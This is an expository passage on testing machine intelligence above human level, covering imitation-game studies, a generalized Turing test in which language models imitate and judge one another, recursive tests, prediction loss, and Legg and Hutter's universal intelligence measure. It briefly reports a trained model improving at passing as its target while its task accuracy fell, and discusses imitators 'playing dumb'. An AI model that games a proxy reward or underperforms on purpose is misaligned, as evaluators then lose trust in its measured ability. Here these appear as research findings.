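People used much less of this information. The study measures their success by sensitivity, on which guessing scores 0. A judge with no preference for the first or second answer is right about 69% of the time at a sensitivity of 1, and about 84% at 2. When people looked for the human answer, their sensitivity was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. When they looked for the machine's answer, it was 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. GPT-5 was far better than people at judging its own answers, with a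 sensitivity of about 2 on both tasks.

This is partly because judges relied on an outdated clue. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than human ones, and judges rightly took length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but many judges still used length as a clue. Its answers did have denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Among judges looking for the machine's answer, frequent chatbot users paid more attention to these differences and did better.

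GPT-4 made a more extreme mistake as a judge. It correctly favored the longer answer when it had to find the machine's, but it also favored the longer answer when it had to find the human's. Its sensitivity on that second task was −1.11, well below guessing, because it treated a real difference in length as a sign of the wrong author. The human judges who preferred GPT-4.5 to real people may have done something similar with slang and short replies.

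These percentages don't carry over directly to a live Turing test. The answers were short written responses to fixed questions, and nobody had instructed the models to sound human. A persona prompt might have removed many of the clues. A live judge can also ask follow-up questions, which may reveal differences that don't appear in a single answer.

Even so, the results weaken Jones and Bergen's claim that a machine with a 50% win rate in the three-party game is indistinguishable from a human. The claim holds for the judges who played, within the margin of error, but a judge who knows which features to look for might still identify the machine most of the time. Passing a test judged by students or online recruits therefore doesn't establish that the machine behaves as people do.

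A judge who found these differences would not be measuring ability. All the answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had full marks, so the classifier could not have told people from machines by how well they understood the stories. It relied on differences in the writing, such as punctuation and typing errors. A version of GPT-5 that used fewer commas and made more typing errors would be harder to detect but would not understand the stories any better.

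## Can an imitation test be redesigned to reach above human level?

The hidden humans and judges in most of these experiments were students or online recruits. One way to make an imitation test harder is to replace them with experts.

### Experts as the target

*Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) proposed such a test. Feigenbaum had worked since the 1960s on expert systems, programs that solve specialist problems using a large store of knowledge about one field. Some of them rivaled the best human specialists, but he wrote that none would pass Turing's test, because each could do only a few things. He thought Turing's game mainly tests breadth, and he wanted to test the quality of a machine's reasoning instead.

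In the Feigenbaum Test, the organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, one member of the US national academies is the hidden human and another is the judge. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague, then decides which party is the human. The organisers may restrict the conversation to technical jargon so that a machine does not fail because its everyday English is poor. The machine passes if the judge in one of the three fields cannot reliably tell it from the human, so it could pass by matching the astrophysicist while knowing almost no molecular biology.

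A pass among academy members would show far more reasoning ability than a pass among students, but the test still has a ceiling. Suppose, as an invented example, that academy members solve 90% of problems of a certain kind. The formula for the best possible judge then implies that a machine is hardest to detect if it also solves 90% of them, compared with 30% in the earlier multiplication example. A machine that solves every problem is easier to detect. A member gets ten in a row right only 35% of the time, so after ten problems the best judge can tell the machine from a member with probability 0.83.

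Feigenbaum himself called it a paradox that an "ultraintelligent computer", a term he took from the statistician I. J. Good, would be "easily discernible" from the elite human. It would offer theories and solutions that no human had reached, and these would hold up when it explained them. A judge who checked them would learn that the machine was above human level, but the machine would lose the game.

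The organisers could choose even stronger players, such as the best mathematician alive or a team with a year to prepare. Each change would raise the test's ceiling, but never above the level of the most able people available.

### Any agent as the target

An imitation test can use a non-human target, meaning the agent being imitated. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines a Generalized Turing Test in which the target can be any agent that exchanges messages, and the judge is another copy of the target.

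Mitropolsky and colleagues define a relation between an imitator *M* and a target *T*, which they call the Turing comparator. A copy of *T* acts as the judge and talks to one hidden party. A coin toss decides whether that party is another copy of *T* or is *M*, which has instructions to imitate *T*. The judge can ask anything, and then says whether the hidden party is the same kind of agent as itself. *M* passes, written *M* ≥ *T*, if the judge is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin that the experimenters choose.

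The roles can also be reversed, with *T* imitating *M* and a copy of *M* as the judge. If *M* passes as *T* but *T* fails as *M*, then *M* > *T*. If both pass, they tie. If both fail, the comparator does not rank them.

An imitation test run in both directions could rank a machine above a human. The machine first tries to convince a human judge that it is human, as in Turing's game. The human then tries to convince another copy of the machine that he is the machine. Turing expected a man who tried to pass as a machine to fail, and in this test that failure counts in the machine's favor.

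The two-way test can also distinguish two systems that an ordinary imitation test cannot. Systems A and B from the earlier argument both pass as human, but only System B can prove theorems that no mathematician has been able to prove. System B can pass as System A by withholding those proofs. When System A tries to pass as System B, the judge is another copy of System B, which can ask for one of the proofs and check the reply. System A cannot supply it, so the comparator ranks System B higher.

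A human judge might not think to ask for such a proof or be able to check one. If the target is the judge, the judge's ability rises with the target's, so the test has no built-in ceiling at human level.

### A trial with nine language models

Mitropolsky and colleagues tried the test on nine language models available in late April 2026, from Ministral 8B, a small model by the French company Mistral, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model imitated and judged every other model, and each also judged copies of itself for comparison. The models played 2,160 games, with 25 or 40 for each pairing. No people took part, so the trial could not show whether any model was above or below human level.

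They gave each model a fooling score, the share of its games as imitator in which the judge accepted it, and a detection score, its accuracy as a judge. The Turing score is the average of the two. They compared the results with outside rankings, including the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models on a set of benchmarks.

| Model | Turing score | Fooling | Detection | Rank on the Intelligence Index |
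|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.810 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.747 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.729 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.708 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.656 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.571 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.471 | 0.495 | 0.448 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.454 | 0.395 | 0.513 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.445 | 0.380 | 0.510 | 9 |

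The Turing scores and the index give the same order, except that Opus swaps places with GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek with Grok. This is striking for a test with no fixed questions or answer key. But the nine models differ greatly in size and quality, and many measures would put an 8-billion-parameter model below Google's best. The agreement shows that the game measures something related to general ability across a wide range, but not that it can order models that are close in ability. Arena, a ranking based on which of two replies people prefer, also differs from the Turing scores on Grok, which it places third.

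Mitropolsky and colleagues defined the Turing score as an average over opponents because the comparator alone does not produce a ranking. A ranking has to be transitive, so that if *M* ≥ *T* and *T* ≥ *U*, then *M* ≥ *U*. At the strictest threshold, ε = 0, this held for just under 60% of such chains of three models. It held more often at larger values of ε, but this is partly automatic, because at ε = 1/2 every model passes against every other.

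Some of these failures may be due to chance. The standard error of a measured advantage over guessing can be as large as seven percentage points when each half of a comparison has 25 games, so with a threshold of exactly zero, many close cases pass or fail by chance.

Transitivity can also fail, more fundamentally, because *T* and *U* may ask different questions. Even if *M* passes as *T* and *T* can pass as *U*, *M* has only shown that it can answer *T*'s questions, and it may fail on *U*'s. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that transitivity approximately holds under several conditions. The main one is that *T*, when judging, sometimes tells the hidden party to imitate *U* and then questions it as *U* would. If *T* does this in only one game in ten, a one-point advantage for the judge in the first comparison can become ten points in the result. They do not claim that current language models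 meet these conditions.

Strong judges were also more accurate in longer games. When Gemini imitated Opus, Opus judged correctly in 40% of games with one round of questions and in 90% with three or more. When Opus imitated Gemini, Gemini's accuracy as judge rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% within three to five rounds. Ministral, a weak judge, accepted Gemini almost every time regardless of the number of rounds, so passing a test judged by Ministral is little evidence of an imitator's ability.

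### Failing for reasons other than ability

If one agent passes as another but not the other way round, the cause may be something other than ability. In an example from Mitropolsky and colleagues, every copy of *T* has the same password stored in its configuration and asks the hidden party for it. An imitator that has never seen the password fails, however able it is.

Suppose two otherwise identical chatbots each have their own password, and the first also has the second's. Only the first can pass as the other, so the comparator ranks it higher, even though the only difference between them is that the first can recite one more string of characters.

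Real agents have many traits that work like passwords, such as writing style and typing speed. Language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, but few people have studied how a given model phrases a refusal or lays out a list. When given a persona, GPT-4.5 passed as human to ordinary judges, but a person trying to pass as GPT-4.5 would probably fail within a minute, if only by typing too slowly. By the comparator's rule, GPT-4.5 would then rank above the person. But the person could still do things that GPT-4.5 could not, so neither was more able than the other under the cautious definition.

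To reduce the handicap of unfamiliarity, Mitropolsky and colleagues also tested a version in which the imitator first questions a copy of the target. In the password example, the imitator can ask for the password. Opus could clearly tell Gemini from a copy of itself in the basic test, but could hardly do so after Gemini had questioned a copy of Opus. Gemini was the same model in both versions, so it failed the basic test because it knew too little about Opus, not because it lacked ability.

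Preparation doesn't always help, though. Gemini imitated Mistral Large less well after questioning it. Mitropolsky and colleagues read ten games from pairings in which preparation had made the imitation worse, and found that the imitator sometimes turned what it had learned into a caricature.

A model can also fail by admitting its identity. In one game, Opus, a model made by Anthropic, was posing as Gemini. When a Gemini judge asked whether it was really an Anthropic model, Opus replied that it would not keep denying it and wrote a haiku that ended "Claude beneath the veil."

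Much of the game was about style. In the games whose questions Mitropolsky and colleagues classified, judges asked at least one question about identity, style, formatting or similar habits in 88.5%, and at least one substantive question, on a subject such as mathematics, science, coding or factual knowledge, in 62.6%. Only 7.2% of the games had substantive questions and none about style or identity. Still, the model judges tested knowledge and reasoning far more often than the human judges in Jones and Bergen's study, who did so in 12% of games.

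In a further experiment, the judges were told to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one substantive question. The share of games in which Opus caught Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, fell from 96% to 28%, and the share for Gemini fell from 55% to 4%. When Opus was also told to ask the hardest questions whose answers it could check, these figures rose to 60% for Qwen3 32B and 20% for Gemini. Opus had therefore relied heavily on style to catch both models. It still caught Ministral, the weakest model, in 24 of 25 games without using style, so its substantive questions could expose that model.

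These results don't show that Qwen3 matched Opus in ability, because Opus may just have asked questions that Qwen3 could answer. To expose a gap in ability, a judge has to find a task that the stronger model can do and the weaker one can't.

The comparator also depends on whether the judge recognises copies of itself. At ε = 0, the strictest threshold, an imitator passes if the judge accepts it at least as often as copies of the judge. GPT-5.4 recognised itself in only 7 of 39 games and nearly always answered that the hidden party was a different model. When Mitropolsky and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it gave that answer in every game, whether it faced Gemini, Opus or a copy of itself. Gemini and Opus therefore both pass as GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 never accepted either of them.

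### Recursive Turing tests

The idea of removing humans from the test predates language models. In 2012, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues replaced both the target and the judge with abstract computer programs in *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*. In their companion paper, cited earlier on the difficulty of imitation, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the human reference in Turing's test "useless below and beyond this level."

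The basic game starts by choosing a target program at random. One option is to make short programs much more likely, with probabilities that halve for each extra bit of length. The target and the imitator then receive the same random string, and each gives an answer. The imitator sees the target's answer afterwards, then both receive a new string. The score depends on how often their answers agree, so a simple comparison replaces the judge. The game tests learning because the imitator does not know in advance which program it faces and has to work that out from the target's behavior.

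Most short programs do nothing interesting, so success against them means little. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore make the test recursive:

1. Choose a large set of programs, with simple ones more likely than complex ones.
2. Let each program imitate many targets from the set, and average its results.
3. Give the programs with better results a higher chance of being targets.
4. Repeat with the new targets.

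They hope that the targets will become more intelligent with each round, raising the test's standard without a human reference. An example with invented figures shows how the weights change. Suppose a simple program has a 90% chance of being the target and a better imitator has a 10% chance, and they score 0.2 and 0.8. If each new weight is the average of the old weight and the score, the chances become 55% and 45%. If the scores stay the same, the next round gives 37.5% and 62.5%, making the better imitator the more likely target.

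The full procedure is uncomputable in general, and the researchers consider even approximate versions intractable. They suggest instead using a rating system like the one for chess players, in which agents play one another in pairs and gain or lose points. The ratings would still be hard to interpret, because a low-ranked agent might imitate a high-ranked one better than the high-ranked one imitates it.

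The companion paper gives an example of such a failure, using the game of matching pennies. In each round, both players choose 0 or 1. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The paper describes three short programs that play each other in both roles. The second program beats the first and the first beats the third, but the second and third tie, so no ranking fits all three results.

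Recursion alone also doesn't fix the problem of playing dumb, because a program that imitates a poor target has to give poor answers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore consider a three-player version in which the target earns a reward for correctly predicting what the questioner will output. An imitator of this target no longer benefits from giving stupid answers, because the target is trying to be right.

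Choosing how to reward the questioner is then difficult. If it earns points only when the target predicts well, it will ask trivial questions that any imitator can handle. Rewarding it only for disagreement between the target and imitator may lead to questions so random that the target can only guess, and the imitator then has to copy guesses. The researchers suggest a weighted mix of the two rewards but do not know which weighting is best.

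### Learning by imitating a stronger model

Imitating a more able target can also improve the imitator. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained to pass as a stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The small model answered a question, and DeepSeek estimated the probability that the answer was its own. The reward was the logarithm of that probability. The small model never received a correct answer or an example of DeepSeek's work.

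The small model's accuracy on new questions rose from 55.7% to 68.8% in school mathematics, from 57.9% to 70.3% in common sense, from 47.9% to 59.8% in database queries and from 38.8% to 44.3% in programming. It remained below DeepSeek's accuracy in all four subjects tested.

The reward worked because DeepSeek was more likely to claim correct answers as its own. In one check, the experimenters made correct answers wrong with a small edit, such as changing a single number. This lowered the reward more than adding a line of text that left the answer correct.

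One run with a different teacher shows that a model can still get better at passing without getting better at the task. When GPT-5 Mini was the target, the small model got slightly better at passing as it on mathematics, but its measured accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1% because it had started to write its final answers in a notation that the scoring program did not accept. GPT-5 Mini had identified 85% of the small model's answers as its own from the start, so the small model had little to learn from it.

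Imitation raised accuracy here because the target was better at the tasks than the imitator. If the target were a person, the same kind of training would encourage a system above human level to reproduce human mistakes.

### Scoring predictions instead of fooling a judge

In an imitation game, the judge sees only the machine's replies. Another test could have the machine assign a probability to everything a person might write next, then compare those probabilities with what the person wrote. Developers first train language models in the same way.

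Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually follows, its loss is −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and 1% gives 6.6 bits. The average loss over a long text is called the log loss, and lower is better.

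A program can use these predictions to compress the text to about as many bits as the total loss, so a test of prediction is also a test of compression. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues trace compression tests for AI to a 1999 proposal by Mahoney, who argued that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing Turing's test.

Let *P* be the true probabilities of what people write next and *Q* the probabilities that the model gives. The expected loss is

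−Σ *P* log₂ *Q* = −Σ *P* log₂ *P* + Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*Q*).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that remains even when predicting with the true probabilities. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero only when they are the same, so the lowest possible loss is the entropy.

In the earlier multiplication example, people answer correctly 30% of the time. If all wrong answers count as one outcome, a system that can multiply and gives the right answer a probability of 99% has an expected loss of 4.7 bits. A system that gives the right answer a probability of 30% has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, the lowest possible. The ability to multiply doesn't have to hurt the score, because a system can work out the right answer and still predict that most people will get it wrong.

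Human performance is not the ceiling of a prediction test. People produce human text without effort, but that does not mean they can predict what other people will write. This holds even though a perfect predictor could also pass as human, by choosing each token at random according to its predicted probabilities.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people with language models in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. One experiment measured how often people correctly guessed the next token of a text. The other used people's judgments about pairs of possible tokens to estimate their perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the log loss. People did worse on both measures than even fairly small language models, such as the smallest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered.

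Prediction loss can therefore place a machine above humans, which no human-based imitation test can do. But that small model was worse than an ordinary adult at most reasoning tasks. It had learned how often tokens follow one another in a huge amount of text, and people have little reason to practise guessing tokens. Its lower loss showed that it was better than people at this one narrow task.

### Must a perfect predictor exceed the writers?

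A stronger claim is that predicting human text well enough would require more intelligence than the people who wrote it have. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting each next word of all the text on the internet. He then asks whether this task requires more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of that text has.

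He argues that it is not. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves, such as "1022117, 1009, 1013". Whoever wrote it could choose the primes first and easily multiply them. The predictor is given the product first, so it has to find the factors to predict the next number. With primes of several hundred digits, the writer's computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no known method can factor the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

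The same applies to less artificial texts. A scientist reporting an experiment has already seen the result, but a predictor that has read only the description of the method has to work it out. To do this as well as possible, the predictor may need to understand the subject better than the scientist does. Yudkowsky concludes that the task language models are trained on is harder than being a human.

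An imitation test does not require a machine to factor large numbers better than a human can. To write a convincing list of products and their factors, the machine can choose the primes first and multiply them, as a person would. If the judge supplies a large product and asks for its factors, a human will usually fail, so the machine does not need to succeed either.

The argument shows that prediction has no ceiling at human level, but it is weaker as a claim about actual models. Reaching the lowest possible loss might require factoring enormous numbers, but a model can lower its loss for a long time by learning spelling, names and common phrases, because very little text consists of lists of factors. Log loss adds all these improvements together, so if two models differ by a hundredth of a bit per token, the difference may come from better mathematics or from better prediction of where people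 put commas.

One can also object to the comparison with being human, because a system could do the predictor's task moderately well without being more intelligent than a person, even though no person could do it perfectly. People also face tasks that nobody does perfectly, such as predicting how others will behave, yet their abilities stop at human level. Room to improve at a task doesn't guarantee that a learner will keep improving.

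A comment on the LessWrong copy of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* adds that people use "GPT" to mean two things, and that "simulator" fits one of them, a model that learned by prediction and can generate text by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions. The distinction matters for testing because a model might predict the results of experiments very well and still make an average student's mistakes when it writes as one. Its log loss could reflect how well it predicts even if its conversation did not.

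Even a perfect score would leave some abilities unmeasured. If no one has ever written down a proof of a theorem, the test can't include that proof. Two systems that both knew the true probabilities of human text would therefore have the same log loss, even if only one could prove the theorem. Extra training can also make a model answer correctly where people usually err. Its loss on human text will then rise as its answers improve, unless it can still predict people's errors.

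### A chess model that outplayed its examples

Chess can test whether a system trained only to predict people can become better than they are. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks only to predict the next move in records of online games. Each network saw only games by players below a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, which is higher than that of any player they learned from but still far below a master's.

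The improvement depended on how the networks chose their moves. If a network picks moves at random according to its predicted probabilities, it plays roughly as the people in its data do, including their mistakes. The researchers lowered a setting called the temperature, which makes likely moves even more likely to be picked. At a very low temperature, the network almost always plays the move with the highest predicted probability.

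Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 15% make each of four different mistakes. A network that reproduces these probabilities finds the best move 40% of the time. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises the best move to 64%. Near zero temperature, the network plays the best move almost every time. The effect is like a vote among many weak players whose mistakes differ. If most of them make the same mistake, the network makes it too. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them, and the researchers suggest that its data were not varied enough.

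The researchers found the improvement by having the networks play against chess engines of known strength and calculating ratings from the results. Measures of resemblance to humans would not have shown this improvement, or would have counted it as a fault. In the example, at half the normal temperature, the network's probabilities have a total variation distance of 0.24 from the human ones, and the best possible judge, shown one move, can tell the network from a human player 62% of the time. The network's log loss in predicting human moves rises from 2.17 to 2.34 bits. Near zero temperature, the network plays best, the judge is right about 80% of the time, and the log loss grows without limit because the network gives almost no probability to the mistakes that 60% of players make.

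## How does universal intelligence score an agent, and where do humans fall on it?

A chess rating depends on a player's results, not on how humanlike the player is. Legg and Hutter applied this kind of scoring to every task that a computer program can describe.

Legg and Hutter started by comparing definitions of human intelligence, most of them from psychologists. Ten of these described an individual who succeeds in an environment by learning about it, and success implies a goal. They condensed these definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

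Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't list abilities such as reasoning, planning or abstract thought, as other definitions do. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities and add that it could also come from capacities that people lack. Legg told the journalist Cyril Fievet that human intelligence is a specific case of a more global concept (*Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, 2005).

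### How much reward an agent collects

To turn the sentence into a number, Legg and Hutter first needed a score for one environment. Comparing agents by total reward is a problem because the result can depend on when one stops counting. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle (one exchange of action, observation and reward). A second agent explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the second leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000 cycles.

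Researchers in reinforcement learning usually settle this by discounting, or counting each reward for less the later it arrives. If a reward loses 5% of its value per step, a reward of 0.7 is worth 0.42 ten steps away and about 0.004 a hundred steps away. An agent scored at this rate has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Someone has to choose the rate, and that choice may change which agent scores higher.

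Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without a separate setting for how much future rewards count, so they include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How much an agent gains by being patient then depends on the environment.

The two-coin game breaks this rule because it can pay a dollar a round forever. Suppose instead that a right guess earns 50 cents in the first round, 25 cents in the second, and so on, for a total of one dollar if every guess is right. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, a player who always guesses "two" can expect 64 cents. A player who guesses "one" for three rounds before switching can expect only 36 cents, because those rounds carry seven eighths of the prize money. The same delay would lose the player less in a game with the same coins but more slowly shrinking prizes, which counts as a separate environment.

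### Why simple environments count for more

The measure includes every computable environment that stays within the limit on reward. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from what has happened so far. It can still behave randomly. For example, a very short program can assign equal probability to heads and tails, even though no program can generate a typical series of coin tosses.

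There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. An agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many may fit what it has seen so far. Occam's razor is the usual advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. Legg and Hutter consider the preference for simple explanations part of intelligence, so they chose weights that make their measure reward it on average.

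A more intelligent agent won't earn more reward in every environment. In another of their examples, a questioner points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or no?" Only players who say "yes" get the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say "yes", but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may survive. Greater intelligence lowers the reward in this environment, but the shooting makes the program that describes the environment longer, so it gets less weight than the same game without the shooting.

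To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of binary digits *x*, it is

*K*(*x*) = min {length of *p* : *U*(*p*) = *x*},

where *p* is a program, its length is in bits, and *U* is the reference machine that runs it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. Most irregular strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are too few short programs to go round, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Legg and Hutter number the computable environments and take the complexity of an environment to be that of its number.

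An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment that has an intricate structure but is perfectly easy, because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. A simple environment can also be hard, since a short program can multiply two random large primes and reward an agent for finding the factors. Legg and Hutter base the weights on complexity because Occam's razor is a rule for comparing whole explanations of what the agent observes, including the parts that don't affect its reward.

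The weight of an environment μ is 2^(−*K*(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. Write *V*(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in μ. The universal intelligence of π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments with a total reward of at most 1. The reference machine accepts only programs of which none is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1, so no agent can score above 1.

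### An example with three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The rewards below are invented.

| | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.334 |
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.353 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.069 |
| Agent C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.328 |

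The human's score is 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.3/32, or 0.334. Agent A matches the human in the first two environments and earns three times as much in the third, which is the hardest for the human. Agent A therefore scores higher, as it should under the cautious definition of "more able".

Agent C also earns three times as much as the human in the hardest environment but ranks below the human. Its extra 0.6 there adds only 0.019 to its score, while its shortfall of 0.1 in the simplest environment lowers the score by 0.025. Agent B, a specialist, has a perfect result in the hardest environment but comes last by a wide margin.

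Agent A does at least as well as the human in every environment, so any positive weights would put it ahead. Agent C does better than the human in one environment and worse in another, and with equal weights it would win by 2.5 to 2.0. C's rank therefore depends on the choice to halve an environment's weight for each additional bit of complexity.

Over the full set of environments, every comparison is like the one with C. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use discounted rewards and a slightly wider set of environments, and prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment gives rewards forever if the agent does what the first would do, and none otherwise. The cautious definition therefore can't rank two agents by their rewards in all these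 environments, so any ranking has to depend on the weights.

### From random choice to AIXI

Legg and Hutter test their formula by checking whether it ranks some familiar kinds of agent sensibly. An agent that chooses its actions at random ranks lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. It still gets some reward, since some environments reward it whatever it does, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern.

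Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low. It plays chess extremely well, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, and the program is useless outside chess. Legg and Hutter note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while people would have to rework Deep Blue.

A very basic learner ranks above Deep Blue. For each observation, it records the rewards that followed each action. It picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Legg and Hutter say that it beats random choice in almost every environment, but they argue this informally rather than prove it, and one of their examples is an exception. In that example, the agent can go "up" or "down" and gets a reward whenever it does something different from last time. Once "down" has brought a reward, the basic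 learner can get stuck choosing it 95% of the time, while a random agent changes its action half the time and so gets more reward.

An agent that remembers the last two cycles can learn to alternate. It may still be shortsighted, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with a playground slide. In cycle *k*, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−*k*−4), climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 2^(−*k*), so an agent that looks only at the next reward will normally rest. If its first action counts as cycle 1, resting forever gives a total reward of 1/16, while climbing at every opportunity gives 1/3. An agent that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb, and it ranks above the others. Legg and Hutter concede that for more complicated agents, it is usually hard to establish by theory which one scores higher.

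They do know which agent comes top. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, show that the whole sum equals the reward an agent can expect in a single mixture of all the environments. It is as if someone drew an environment at random, with simple ones more likely, and put the agent into it without saying which one it was. (The weights may add up to less than 1, in which case some draws produce no environment and no reward.)

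The best strategy in this lottery is to track the probability of every environment and update it as evidence comes in. Suppose one environment has a length of 2 bits and another has 5. The simpler one starts out eight times as likely. If the agent's observations had a 1% probability in the simpler environment and a 50% probability in the more complex one, the more complex one becomes about six times as likely. The agent then considers every possible future, weighs each by these probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

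This agent, AIXI, has the highest universal intelligence because it maximises the quantity the formula measures, provided that it and the formula use the same reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general result that an agent has the maximum score if and only if it is optimal in the mixture. AIXI's top score is expected, since Hutter defined AIXI first and the measure grew out of his theory of it.

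Leike and Hutter point out that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because one environment gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does and another never gives any. The lowest score belongs to a variant of AIXI that does the same calculation to get as little reward as possible. AIXI itself has the highest score, but that doesn't mean it does best in every environment. Leike and Hutter also report that it does not always learn to act optimally in the long run, even by a weak standard that another theoretical agent meets. AIXI stops exploring when it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains, so it may never discover something better.

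No computer can run AIXI, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and, as Legg (2008) notes in *Machine Super Intelligence*, the theory assumes infinite computing resources. But Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. If later rewards count for less and less, an agent can get close by storing AIXI's actions for the first thousand or million steps in a table, whatever it does after that.

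### Where do humans fall?

The formula does not refer to humans, judges or human answers, so it does not cap scores at human level. The highest possible score is AIXI's. People who get bored or lose count surely score below that. Leike and Hutter's proof implies that, at least in their version of the measure, some computable agent scores higher than anyone who scores below AIXI. The proof does not show how to build such an agent, and the table it relies on would be impossibly large.

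Judging whether a system is above human level requires a score for humans, which the formula doesn't supply. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, where they can spot the pattern and exploit it, but are unsure about complex ones. Much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses, and they wonder whether people might score no higher than some machine learning programs. They write that this "is difficult to know without experimental results."

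An experiment to score humans would have to settle several things that the formula leaves open. Experimenters must choose which person or group to test, as with any claim about human level, and how to present the environments. Whether observations appear as digits or as a colored picture may matter a great deal to a person, but it makes no difference to a program, which receives them as symbols. Experimenters must also decide how to handle repeated attempts, because expected reward is an average over many fresh starts. They can reset a program before each attempt, but a person can meet an environment for the first time only once.

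A human score would also have to cover enough environments. The three weights in the example add up to 0.406. If these were three environments out of infinitely many, the others could have a combined weight of up to 0.594. Agent A leads the human by only 0.019, so a small shortfall in the untested environments could reverse the order. To prove that A ranks higher, a tester would need a lead greater than the combined weight of those environments, or some other reason to think that A's advantage holds there too.

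Abilities beyond human level may also add very little to the score. Suppose, for illustration, that chess takes 1,000 bits to describe. Its weight is then about 10^−301, so the difference between a novice and a perfect player would have almost no effect on the score. Many variants of chess would also count, but each would add only a tiny weight. A machine could gain more by outdoing people at tasks that are hard but quick to describe, such as factoring.

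In their survey of tests, Legg and Hutter mention a way to account for what people already know, which is to measure the length of an environment's description given background knowledge such as the text of Wikipedia. Wikipedia explains the rules of chess, so the additional description of chess could be short, and chess would weigh far more. But someone would have to choose the background text, and a text full of human interests would favor tasks people have practised.

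### Legg and Hutter on the Turing test

Legg and Hutter compare their measure with the Turing test on three main points. Their measure gives every agent a number instead of a pass or a fail, which helps researchers compare learning programs that are far below human level. It doesn't need a panel of judges to decide whether something is intelligent, and its range runs from random choice to AIXI.

The first point is weaker than it looks, because a Turing test can also report a win rate. The third point matters more for measuring ability above human level. In 2007, Legg and Hutter could also object that no system was close to passing an unrestricted Turing test, so the test gave researchers little guidance. Jones and Bergen's results have weakened that objection.

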